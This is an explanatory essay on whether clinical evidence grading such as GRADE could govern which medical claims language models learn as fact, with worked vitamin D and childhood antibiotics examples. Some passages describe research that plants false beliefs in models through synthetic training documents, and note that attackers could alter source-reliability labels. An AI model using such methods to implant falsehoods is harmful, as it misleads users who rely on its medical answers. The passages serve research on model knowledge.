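# Could evidence grading from clinical science govern what AI models learn as fact?

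## What would it mean to grade what a model learns?

In clinical research, evidence grading means rating how much to trust the combined result of all the studies on a question. GRADE, the most widely used system, rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers produce these ratings for doctors, patients and the panels that write medical guidance.

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on an enormous amount of text, in which a trial report, a newspaper story about the trial and a forum post disputing it all have the same standing. The proposal is to use clinical evidence ratings in that training, so that the better the evidence for a medical claim, the more firmly a model learns it.

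### How a model picks up facts

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. In post-training, examples and rewards shape how the model answers. Most of what a model knows about the world comes from pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements carry no true/false labels at this stage. The algorithm processes a sentence reporting a trial result in the same way as one repeating a rumour.

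Repetition, however, matters a great deal. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracks OLMo-7B, an open model, as it trains on newly inserted facts. The probability it assigns to the right answer jumps just after each exposure to a fact, then falls while the fact is absent. Knowledge builds up because these small gains accumulate faster than they fade.

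Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how many times a model must encounter a fact to learn it. They invented 2,048 facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, wrote a few hundred short documents paraphrasing each one, and mixed these into the training text of small models at controlled rates. On four-choice questions in English, accuracy was 34% for facts the model had never encountered, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at about 96% near 1,000. Nobody can count exposures so exactly in ordinary web text, but *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that a fact's estimated frequency there also strongly predicts whether the model recalls it.

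Truth can still make some difference to what a model learns. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model scored 59%, though smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the same model scored 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the length of the answers. Models did favor the correct solution over one false rule of a different construction,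 so consistency alone does not determine the outcome. These are small models doing school mathematics, which is very different from medicine, but a medical misconception that thousands of pages repeat with the same rationale looks more like the consistent rule than like random error.

A model can also come to track truth indirectly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) builds a toy world in which some statements are false and neighbouring statements tend to be true or false together, as they do when one speaker is careful and another careless. In that world, working out whether a passage is truthful helps to predict what comes next, so ordinary training rewards it. The mechanism depends on reliable text being recognisable, which is one reason to think that marks of reliability might have some effect.

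### What "learn as fact" means

Here, a model learns a claim as fact when it treats the claim as true in answering related questions, not merely when it can repeat it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) calls this "internalizing" the claim. In the paper's example, a model that has internalized the false statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will suggest travelling to Rome when someone asks how to get to the tower.

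Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned the idea into a set of tests. For example, they trained a model on documents written as though bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety protocols for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked whether the false temperature affected the results. They also had a second model argue against the claim over several turns, and compared the first model's internal activity on the planted claim with its activity on true ones. Plausible falsehoods planted this way generally passed the tests, while blatant ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, held up much less well. When the researchers instead put the false claim in the model's instructions, the model used it in its work but often abandoned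 it when challenged. The proposal concerns what a model learns in training, which differs in this way from what it is told in a prompt.

The definition fits claims that are simply true or false better than it fits the many medical claims that are probably true, or that describe a real but trivially small effect. A model that has properly learned such a claim should also reflect any doubt about it in its answers to related questions.

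### The vocabulary of clinical research, through one question

The first hints that taking vitamin D might prevent colds and other respiratory infections came from laboratory work and from observational studies, which compare people without assigning their treatment or exposure. People with low vitamin D in their blood had more infections, but they may also differ from others in ways that make them sicker regardless of vitamin D. *From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion*, a 2026 review, lists age, obesity, frailty, other illnesses and less time outdoors as possible explanations for the similar pattern in COVID-19.

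A randomised trial deals with the problem by assigning people to vitamin D or a placebo by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck and by treatment. Some vitamin D trials found protection and others found none. Trial size seems to explain part of the disagreement, at least for COVID-19. *Vitamin D, acute respiratory infections, and Covid-19* (Autier, Doi and colleagues, 2025) describes trials from 2006 to 2021 that suggested a benefit, and larger ones from 2022 that did not confirm it in COVID-19 patients.

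When dozens of trials conflict, a reader can find one to support almost any answer. A systematic review guards against this by using a method fixed in advance to find, appraise and summarise all the research on a question. For *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections*, Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues (2025) registered their protocol and searched five databases for trials newer than those in their 2021 review. They assessed 900 studies and found six that qualified. They obtained usable data from three of these and added them to the 43 trials they already had.

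The next step was a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of several studies into one estimate. Forty trials with 61,589 participants compared vitamin D with a placebo, and the pooled odds ratio was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.00. An odds ratio below 1 favours vitamin D. If 60 of every 100 people on placebo caught an infection, a ratio of 0.94 would mean that 58 or 59 of every 100 on vitamin D did. The interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, here from a modest benefit to none.

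The 2021 version of the same review reported a protective effect, with an odds ratio of 0.92 and an interval from 0.86 to 0.99. The new version reports no statistically significant protection, although the estimate hardly changed, because the upper end of its interval is now above 1. A training corpus that includes both versions therefore contains two conclusions that sound opposite but are based on nearly the same numbers. A model that learned either one as an unqualified fact would have learned a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

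The concept for this situation is certainty of evidence. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines it as the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. Reviewers rate it separately for each outcome because a treatment may have good evidence for one and poor evidence for another, as BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains. The rating depends on more than the interval. For instance, Jolliffe and colleagues found a lopsided pattern among their trials, which can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

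A rating of this kind describes how strong the evidence for a claim is. It doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because well-supported claims sometimes turn out to be false and a weakly supported one may be right.

The guideline comes last. It is a set of recommendations from a professional or official body. The Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists, issued one on vitamin D in 2024. For adults with a reason to take the vitamin, it generally favours low daily doses over occasional large ones. The strength of such a recommendation depends on the evidence, but also on harms, costs and what patients value.

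All of these documents end up in training text, in proportions that have little to do with their quality. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched Dolma, an open training corpus of about three trillion tokens, for the titles of systematic reviews by the Cochrane Collaboration, an international organisation that specialises in them. The number of times a title occurred fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest, since older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. Because models learn repeated claims more readily, a superseded conclusion starts with an advantage over its replacement.

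### Four forms of the proposal

The simplest approach is to filter the training data by dropping documents whose claims rest on weak evidence. Developers could instead keep every document but weight the well-supported ones more heavily, for example by showing them to the model more often. They could also label each document with a source tag, which marks where it comes from or how reliable it is, and let the model learn how much to trust documents with that tag. Or they could write new text that states each claim along with how certain it is, and train on that.

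Filtering and weighting change a model's exposure to claims. This can make it recall one claim better than another, but the model doesn't learn why. If the claim that vitamin D prevents colds appears 100 times in training instead of 1,000, the model will probably recall the claim less reliably, rather than reliably recall that it has weak support. If filtering removes a dubious claim entirely, the model will also be poorly prepared to answer a patient who has heard it.

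Labelling and rewriting put the grade into the text, where a model could in principle learn it along with the claim. Much of the technique for rewriting already exists. Slocum and colleagues had one model write tens of thousands of varied documents (papers, news articles, textbook passages) consistent with a chosen claim, then trained another model on them. The second model learned most of the plausible claims as fact even though they were false, so the method will work about as well for a wrong grade as for a right one.

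### Evidence and endorsement

A label for the vitamin D claim could read "40 trials, small effect, interval reaches no effect" or "endorsed by a professional society". Anyone can check the first label against the trials, but checking the second only establishes what the society has said. The society may have had reasons, such as cost or caution, unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Discussions of "trusted medical sources" tend to treat the two kinds of label as equivalent, probably because they often agree, especially for an organisation like Cochrane, whose standing comes from appraising evidence well.

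*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that check claims against retrieved documents. It proposes that the content of the evidence should decide the verdict, while a reliability label on the source should affect only the model's confidence and its decision to look for more evidence. The test swaps the "high" and "low" labels but leaves the evidence text and source names unchanged. In 49 of 50 comparisons across five models, confidence and searching changed as proposed, so the models do treat such labels as signals of reliability. The paper argues that the labels should not affect the verdict because they are assigned from outside, and an attacker could change them without changing the evidence.

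*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) uses a common four-level scale of evidence strength, based partly on the letter grades of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an official panel that recommends for or against services such as screening tests. The panel gives a D when it advises against a service and an I when the evidence is insufficient. The paper converts both grades to "very low", so a service the panel advises against shares a level with one that nobody has studied well enough. A separate truth label distinguishes them by marking the first "false" and the second "uncertain". A training label that copied only the evidence level would lose this difference.

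### Has anyone trained a model this way?

No developer or research group appears to have reported training a model's factual knowledge on formal grades such as GRADE's, at least in work published up to December 2026. The nearest case is *Med-R³*, a medical question-answering system from Peking University and the Chinese company Baichuan. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) train the model to search a library of papers, encyclopedia entries, books and guidelines while it reasons. In one of the three training stages, another language model scores each retrieved document on a six-level evidence hierarchy, from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest), and the average score forms part of the reward.

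So a ranking of evidence does act as a training signal here, but it mainly shapes what the model looks for and leaves the facts it absorbed in pretraining largely unchanged. The ladder is also cruder than GRADE. In *Med-R²* (2025), Lu and colleagues use a ladder of this kind to rank retrieved documents by type of study, with systematic reviews and meta-analyses at the top, randomised trials second and expert opinion last. Both vitamin D reviews would sit on the top step, however certain their conclusions. Lu and colleagues also describe their score as measuring the documents' "authority", which again confuses evidence with endorsement.

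Baichuan's commercial model, M2 Plus, draws on six kinds of source, including original studies, evidence reviews and clinical guidelines, according to Pandaily's *Baichuan releases “M2Plus”, an Evidence-Augmented Medical Model* (2025). The announcement mentions no formal grades.

Tayebi Arasteh studied whether 22 open models pick up evidence grades without being trained on them. He left the models unchanged and fitted a simple statistical classifier to their internal activity as they processed clinical claims. The classifier could partly recover the grade of the evidence, with a median score of 71.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Much of that signal came from the wording of the claims, and it did not carry over to new topics or other grading systems. When he asked the models to state the grade themselves, they did no better than chance. It is not yet known whether training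 on grades would close the gap between what the classifier recovers and what the models state.

A company could also have tried it privately. Most developers do not fully disclose their pretraining data, as Vladika and colleagues note, so if one already filters or weights medical text by the quality of its evidence, there would be little sign of it in the literature.

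## How does clinical science grade a body of evidence?

Evidence grading goes back to 1979, when the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, a panel that advised on routine check-ups, sorted evidence by type of study. It ranked randomised trials highest and the opinions of respected authorities lowest, and gave each recommendation a letter from A to E. Other organisations then devised their own scales, so doctors who read guidance from several of them had to learn what each scale's letters and numbers meant.

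The GRADE Working Group formed in 2000, partly to end this confusion, and more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use its method. Raters judge all the studies of an outcome together. They start from the type of study, but other considerations can override it. The instructions grew for two decades, and *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) describes the resulting guidance as out of date and poorly organised. In 2025, Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada and his colleagues published Core GRADE, a seven-part series in the *BMJ* that cuts the method down to its essential steps.

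The process ends with a rating at one of four levels of certainty. The definitions in the table follow *Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), and the wording follows *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Certainty | Where the true effect lies | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Close to the estimate, with great confidence | The treatment improves the outcome |
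| Moderate | Probably close, but possibly substantially different | The treatment likely improves the outcome |
| Low | Possibly substantially different | The treatment may improve the outcome |
| Very low | Probably substantially different | We are very uncertain whether it does |

In a review that follows this convention, "likely" and "may" are technical terms. In most other medical writing they have no fixed meaning.

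### Setting the question

Reviewers begin by specifying a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome, which *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) abbreviates to PICO. For example, they might ask whether children at risk of urinary infections (the population) who take low-dose antibiotics for at least two months (the intervention) have fewer repeat infections (the outcome) than children on a placebo (the comparison). The grade applies only to that combination, so it doesn't extend to adults or to side effects in the same children.

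Reviewers decide how broadly to frame the question. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, recommend a broad question because it brings in more studies and the answer applies to more people. But reviewers may then pool groups in whom the treatment works differently. If they suspect such a difference, they should write it down in advance, state which group they expect to benefit more, and ideally make no more than three such predictions.

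The predictions can be wrong. One team reviewed when to start HIV drugs in people who also had tuberculosis. The team expected early treatment to be worse for patients with very low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, but the trials gave weak evidence of the opposite.

The reviewers then choose a statistical model to pool the results. A fixed-effect model assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect. A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between trials and gives a wider confidence interval when the trials disagree.

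### The starting level

A body of randomised trials starts at high certainty, and a body of observational studies starts at low. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) justify the gap by residual confounding, meaning differences between the treated and untreated groups that remain after statistical adjustment. Researchers can adjust only for factors they have recorded and measured properly, such as age or smoking.

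Official guides differ slightly on this step. NHMRC also starts non-randomised trials at high, whereas Core GRADE starts every non-randomised study at low.

### Five reasons for rating down

Raters next look for five kinds of problems. A serious problem generally lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one can lower it by two, though no rating can fall below "very low".

**Risk of bias** concerns how researchers ran the studies. In a well-run trial, the people enrolling patients can't find out which treatment the next patient will get (concealed allocation), patients and staff don't know who is receiving what (blinding), and few patients drop out. Raters check each study against a list of such safeguards and label the whole study low or high risk. They have a lot of freedom in deciding how many failures make a study high risk. Guyatt and colleagues cite three reviews with different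 thresholds: one failed item in a review of stomach-protecting drugs, two out of seven in a review of red meat, and three out of eight in a review of antipsychotics and fractures. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two failures reasonable and a higher one questionable, but concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias.

Raters then judge the studies as a group. If the high-risk studies carry most of the statistical weight, with suggested cut-offs of 55% or 65%, raters normally lower the rating by one level. If the better studies carry enough weight, raters compare their results with those of the high-risk studies. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the better trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by an average of 1.0 day, while the high-risk trials found 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the better trials and did not lower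 the rating. If the results had agreed, the reviewers would have kept all the trials and still not lowered the rating, because agreement suggests that the flaws had little effect.

Raters can also excuse a flaw that would have pushed the result in the opposite direction. In unblinded trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors who knew a patient was taking an extra drug would tend to report more side effects. The trials found no increase in side effects, so the lack of blinding makes that finding more convincing.

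**Inconsistency** means that the studies' results differ and nobody can explain why. Raters judge it mostly by eye from a forest plot, which charts each study's estimate with its confidence interval. They look at how far apart the estimates are, how much the intervals overlap and whether the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold that matters. The I² statistic estimates how much of the variation exceeds chance, but Guyatt and colleagues warn that it can mislead. If an explanation that the reviewers predicted in advance credibly accounts for the disagreement, they split the evidence and grade each group separately.

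**Indirectness** is a mismatch between the question and the studies used to answer it. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, are most concerned about surrogate outcomes, such as a laboratory measurement that stands in for something patients care about. In one of their examples, randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. The omicron variant then changed the part of the virus that the antibodies bind to, and laboratory tests showed that they neutralised it much less well. Although nobody had found a fault in the original trials, the WHO panel now treated them as very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. A grade in a training corpus could therefore go out of date without any new trial.

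**Imprecision** concerns the width of the confidence interval, and whether raters mark evidence down for it depends on which claim they are grading. They can rate their certainty that a treatment has any effect, or that the effect exceeds the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. In Guyatt and colleagues' main example, a meta-analysis found that corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Raters who ask whether the drugs save any lives don't rate down, since the whole interval lies on the side of benefit. If they ask whether the drugs save an important number of lives and set the threshold at 10 per 1,000, the interval crosses it and they take off a level. At a threshold of 5 they don't, so the rating of the same trials depends on a value judgment about how many lives count as important.

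If 60 of every 100 people on placebo caught an infection, the pooled interval from the vitamin D trials would run from about three fewer infections per 100 people to no difference. A panel that considers any difference under five per 100 unimportant could rate its certainty that vitamin D makes little or no difference, and would have no reason to lower that rating for imprecision. A panel rating the claim that vitamin D prevents some infections would have to lower its rating. A training label therefore has to belong to a precisely worded claim, because "the evidence on vitamin D" has no single grade. *GRADE guidance 36*, an update to the method, likewise allows different inconsistency ratings of the same evidence for different targets.

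Very wide intervals can lower a grade by two levels. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. To decide between one level and two, Guyatt and colleagues suggest asking whether it is better to say that the lower dose "likely" reduces deaths or that it "may". They choose "may" and so take off two levels. This is a sensible check on the arithmetic, but it means the wording sometimes determines the grade instead of following from it.

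Raters also distrust large effects found in small numbers of patients. When the interval does not cross the threshold but the treatment appears to cut risk by more than about 30% or 40%, they check whether the pooled trials include as many patients as a single well-planned trial would need. If not, they still lower the rating, because later trials often fail to reproduce such large early effects.

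**Publication bias** arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues describe an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Only 14 of these were published, and 11 of the 14 were presented as positive.

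Investigators could count the missing trials there because the agency had the records. Reviewers usually have to guess. They can use a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision and looks lopsided if small negative studies are missing. Statistical tests for this lopsidedness need at least ten studies, and small trials can also show larger benefits for other reasons, such as poorer methods. Raters therefore record publication bias only as "undetected" or "strongly suspected". A set of small, manufacturer-funded trials is enough to raise suspicion.

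### Reasons for rating up

Observational evidence starts with a low rating, but raters can raise it, mainly when the effect is large. A relative risk (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other) above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it two. Guyatt and colleagues base these limits on modelling studies, which found that confounding is unlikely to produce a relative risk above 2 and very unlikely to produce one above 5. For instance, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs. Nobody would run a trial of this, but raters can move the observational evidence up to moderate.

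A dose-response gradient, in which greater exposure goes with a greater effect, can also raise the rating, but it is more likely to mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee were more likely to get pancreatic cancer. Smoking was the real cause, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

The third reason to rate evidence up is confounding that works against the observed effect. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the rest, the imbalance can't explain the benefit and probably hides part of it. The GRADE Working Group requires raters to consider this possibility, but Core GRADE lists only large effects and dose-response gradients as reasons.

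### Grading the antibiotics trials

Doctors often give children low doses of antibiotics for months after a urinary infection to try to prevent another. Cochrane's *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children* first appeared in 2001, and Gabrielle Williams and Jonathan Craig published its third update in 2019. An earlier version called for large, properly randomised, double-blind studies to find out whether the treatment worked. The 2019 version concludes that antibiotics "may reduce the risk" of repeat infections with symptoms, though the reduction may be small. Vladika and colleagues use the two versions to illustrate how a medical verdict changes. They date the earlier conclusion to 2011, but the wording may come from an older version.

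The 2019 review includes 16 randomised studies with 2,036 children. Six of them, with 1,088 children, compared antibiotics with a placebo or no treatment, and others compared one drug or dose with another. Because the studies are randomised, the evidence starts with a rating of high certainty.

The 16 studies have obvious problems with risk of bias. Only one was at low risk in every respect, and most reported their methods so badly that the reviewers couldn't judge the risk. A team that labels a study high risk for one failure would probably lower the rating by one level here, though a more lenient team might not.

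When the reviewers combined all the studies that compared antibiotics with a placebo or no treatment, they got a relative risk of 0.75, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.98. That ranges from a 72% reduction in infections to nearly twice as many. When they used only the studies with concealed allocation, they got 0.68, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.95. Removing data usually widens an interval. This one probably narrowed because the random-effects model widens the interval when trial results differ, as those of the poorer trials apparently did. Cochrane reports greater certainty in the second estimate because the studies were better designed, which is broadly in line with Core GRADE.

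Suppose that 20 of every 100 untreated children have another infection. On the better estimate, about 14 of every 100 treated children would have one, with an interval of 10 to 19. Reviewers who ask whether antibiotics have any benefit needn't lower the evidence's grade for imprecision. If they ask whether antibiotics prevent at least three infections per 100 children, they should lower it, because antibiotics could prevent as few as one.

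The trials enrolled the right kind of patient and measured the right outcome, so indirectness is not much of a concern. Reviewers would probably rate publication bias as "undetected", although six or so trials are too few to test for it.

These choices lead to different grades. If reviewers use the trials with concealed allocation, set any benefit as the target and take off one level for the remaining bias, the grade is moderate. Changing the target to three infections per 100 makes it low. Reviewers who used the estimate from all trials could take off two levels for imprecision and one for bias, making it very low. The published conclusion uses "may", GRADE's wording for low certainty. Skyscape's *Long-Term Antibiotics for Preventing Recurrent Urinary Tract Infection in Children*, a separate summary for clinicians, grades the findings "C", citing study limitations and inconsistency. Taking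 off one level for each of those would also lower randomised evidence from high to low.

A low-certainty grade seems the best answer to questions like this, where a benefit is plausible but the trials are poor. However, the grade is easily lost when others report the conclusion. *Management of Vesicoureteral Reflux*, a later article on children whose urine flows back towards the kidneys, quotes the same 2019 review as reporting that the drugs make "little or no difference". Vladika and colleagues label the 2019 conclusion "supported", and their scheme would give the same label to a treatment with high-certainty evidence.

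The Italian guideline *Antibiotic Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Urinary Tract Infections in Children* has an example of rating up from the same field. For children with hydroureteronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney and the tube that drains it, the panel pooled three observational studies. Infections recurred in 20% of the children on antibiotics and 41% of the others, a relative risk of 0.49 with an interval from 0.35 to 0.69. The panel recorded a serious risk of bias but still rated the evidence up for a "strong association". Core GRADE, which came out later, would not allow this, because it reserves rating up for studies without such flaws and requires an interval that excludes effects weaker than the threshold of 0.5.

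### Why the strength of a recommendation is separate

GRADE records the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence, because a recommendation also depends on harms, costs and patients' values. Recommendations are either strong or conditional, and either for or against a treatment. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) ranks costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity below the other considerations, though they matter most when a panel is deciding for a whole population.

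High certainty can therefore lead to a conditional recommendation, for example when a drug certainly works but has side effects that only some patients would accept. For the antibiotics, the harm to consider is resistance. In three studies, treated children had 2.4 times the risk of an infection resistant to the drug, though the interval, from 0.62 to 9.26, is very wide. Cochrane suggests reserving the treatment for children at high risk of another infection. That advice depends on both the trials and how much weight one gives to resistance.

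Conversely, GRADE guidance discourages strong recommendations on weak evidence, and Guyatt allows them only in special circumstances. A panel might strongly recommend a treatment despite poor evidence if patients would otherwise probably die. The WHO's strong advice against the outdated COVID-19 antibodies relied on indirect evidence, but it is hard to fault because the drugs were very unlikely to work.

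Panels make strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence far more often than the guidance suggests they should. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examines the WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 that used GRADE and rated both certainty and strength. They contained 456 recommendations, of which 289 were strong. Of the strong recommendations, 55% were based on evidence of low certainty (95) or very low certainty (65).

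In a 2016 follow-up, Alexander, Brito and colleagues reviewed each of those 160 recommendations. Only 25 fitted one of the five situations in which GRADE accepts the combination. For another 33, the panel had underrated evidence that was of moderate or high certainty. A further 29 were statements of good practice, and the remaining 73, or 46%, should have been conditional.

So a developer who took "strongly recommended by the WHO" to mean "well supported" would have been wrong about many of the claims in these guidelines. Inferring weak evidence from a conditional recommendation is no more reliable.

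The letter grades of the US Preventive Services Task Force combine the two judgments. An A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit (benefit minus harms). A B means either high certainty of a moderate net benefit or moderate certainty of a moderate or substantial one. A C means at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small. The letters suit a doctor deciding which screening tests to offer, but a reader can't tell from a B alone whether the certainty is high or moderate. A C may even rest on better evidence than a B, because the lower letter can reflect a smaller benefit.

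### When nobody can run a trial

The main objection to GRADE is that observational studies start at a low level. Researchers can't randomly assign people to decades of air pollution, and they can rarely assign whole countries to a tax on sugar. Critics, many of them in public health and nutrition, argue that evidence in such fields is rated lower because of the questions they study rather than any fault in their research. NHMRC accepts that randomised trials are not always the best design for public health decisions. It notes that the US Community Preventive Services Task Force, which assesses public health programmes, counts several other designs as strong evidence, including cohort studies that follow people forward in time.

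GRADE's defenders reply that confounding remains a problem even when a trial is impossible. They say a low rating reflects how much anyone can know from the available studies, and the coffee research shows how convincing a false pattern can look. They also note that observational evidence can earn a higher rating. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer by much more than a factor of five, so observational evidence for that link can reach high certainty. Guyatt and colleagues add treatments such as insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Patients had done so badly without these treatments, and improved so much with them, that nobody saw a need for a formal study.

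Some harms can be established without a comparison group. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. These events are so rare in people who haven't had the procedure that Guyatt and colleagues count the figures as high-certainty evidence.

Raters can also use ROBINS-I, a checklist for non-randomised studies, to assess confounding in each study instead of deducting for it at the start. Guyatt and colleagues say the final grades should be the same either way. They also offer a version in which evidence with a large effect or a credible dose-response gradient starts with a grade of moderate or high.

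The reply is convincing for large effects but much less convincing for modest ones. Suppose a pollutant really does raise the risk of heart disease by 20%. Its relative risk of 1.2 will never reach the threshold of 2, however many careful studies agree on it. A clear dose-response gradient might raise the evidence to moderate. Without one, it stays at low, the same grade as claims backed by a few small, contradictory studies. A cautious grade is reasonable for any single claim of this size, since confounding could produce an effect this small. But a developer who trained a model only on claims of moderate certainty or better would leave out much of what researchers know about diet, pollution and public policy. A label that gave the reason for the grade, such as "consistent observational studies, no trials possible", would avoid some of that loss.

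## Do the grades predict which findings will last?

A developer who gives well-graded claims more weight in training assumes that those claims are more likely to hold up. If low-certainty findings survived new research as often as high-certainty ones, the weighting would make a model learn less from claims that were just as reliable. GRADE's rules for lowering a certainty rating rest largely on expert judgment, so the ratings' predictive value has to be tested against data.

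Researchers usually test the grades by comparing a graded meta-analysis with the same meta-analysis after more trials have been added. They call the effect estimate stable if it has changed little.

### What people expect a grade to mean

GRADE attaches no numbers to its four levels. To find out what numbers people have in mind, Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015), in *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*, surveyed 244 people who write or use systematic reviews. They asked for the minimum chance, at each grade, that an effect would not change substantially as new studies appeared. The answers came out at 86% for high certainty, 61% for moderate and 34% for low; the researchers had set the minimum for very low at zero. Writers and users of reviews gave similar figures, so the grades convey much the same thing to both groups.

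These minimums imply ranges of 86% or more for the high grade, 61% to 85% for moderate, 34% to 60% for low, and 33% or less for very low.

### Grading the early trials

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) tested those expectations in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*. They started with 50 findings from 37 Cochrane reports. Each finding was based on more than eight randomised trials and had been graded high by the Cochrane reviewers. For each one, they pooled only the earliest trials, such as the first four or six, and wrote up the result as if no others existed. This gave them 160 documents. Thirteen professional reviewers who did not know the final results then graded the documents, with two independently grading each one.

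The team compared each early estimate with the final one. They counted the early estimate as stable if its statistical significance had not changed and its size was still similar, and they tried three definitions of "similar".

The raters graded 17 documents high, 68 moderate, 51 low and 24 very low. Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% of high-certainty estimates were stable on the strictest definition and 76% on the other two, whereas survey respondents had expected at least 86%. Very low estimates were stable much more often than expected, at 54% on the strictest definition. Moderate estimates were about as stable as respondents expected.

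Of the 17 estimates with the top grade, 12 or 13 held, two or three fewer than the 15 needed to meet the expectation. The figure for very low certainty is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 33% to 74%.

The team used the concordance index, or C-index, to measure how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones. The index is the share of pairs of one stable and one unstable estimate in which the stable one has the higher grade, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on the definition of stability, and the highest upper confidence limit was only 0.67.

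A score near 1 was unrealistic because there are only four grades and 119 of the 160 documents received one of the middle two, so many pairs tied. If stability had matched the midpoint of each range that people expected, the same spread of grades would have scored about 0.75. The actual scores are closer to what guessing would produce than to 0.75.

The researchers' explanation in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* is that many of the low and very low grades were too strict. Two of the researchers belong to the GRADE Working Group and three helped write the guidance the raters used, so they had no obvious motive to find fault with it.

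Another possible explanation is how the study chose its findings. All 50 eventually earned a high grade, so the sample excluded questions on which trials kept conflicting or which too few researchers pursued. Weak early evidence was therefore more likely to hold up in this sample than it usually is, and low grades would look too strict even if they were right for medical claims in general. Inexperience may also have contributed, since six of the 13 raters had used GRADE for no more than five reviews.

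### What happens when Cochrane updates a review

Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) avoided this selection problem in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*. They compared the original and updated versions of Cochrane reviews, whatever the grade.

In 207 such pairs, the odds of low or very low evidence rising to moderate or high were 2.1 times the odds of moderate or high evidence moving down (confidence interval 1.19 to 4.12). Nine of the 39 reviews that started at very low rose to moderate or high, and no review fell from moderate or high to very low.

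That result means that a low grade stored in a training corpus is more likely to go out of date than a high one, but the estimate it describes may have hardly changed. Djulbegovic and colleagues checked the estimates by dividing the odds ratio in one version of a review by the odds ratio in the other, so a result of 1 meant no overall shift. The average was 1.02 both where the grade had risen and where it had fallen. The researchers had expected weaker evidence to show larger benefits. They concluded that current grading methods urgently need refinement, but they did not reject the principle that better evidence deserves more trust.

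The data are too limited to support such a strong conclusion. The two averages are based on 33 and 16 meta-analyses, and the interval for the smaller group runs from 0.44 to 2.37, which is compatible with a very large difference in either direction. An average near 1 can also result from large changes in opposite directions that cancel out. When the team ignored direction, the median change was a factor of 1.12 where the grade had risen, 1.21 where it had fallen and 1.13 where it had stayed the same.

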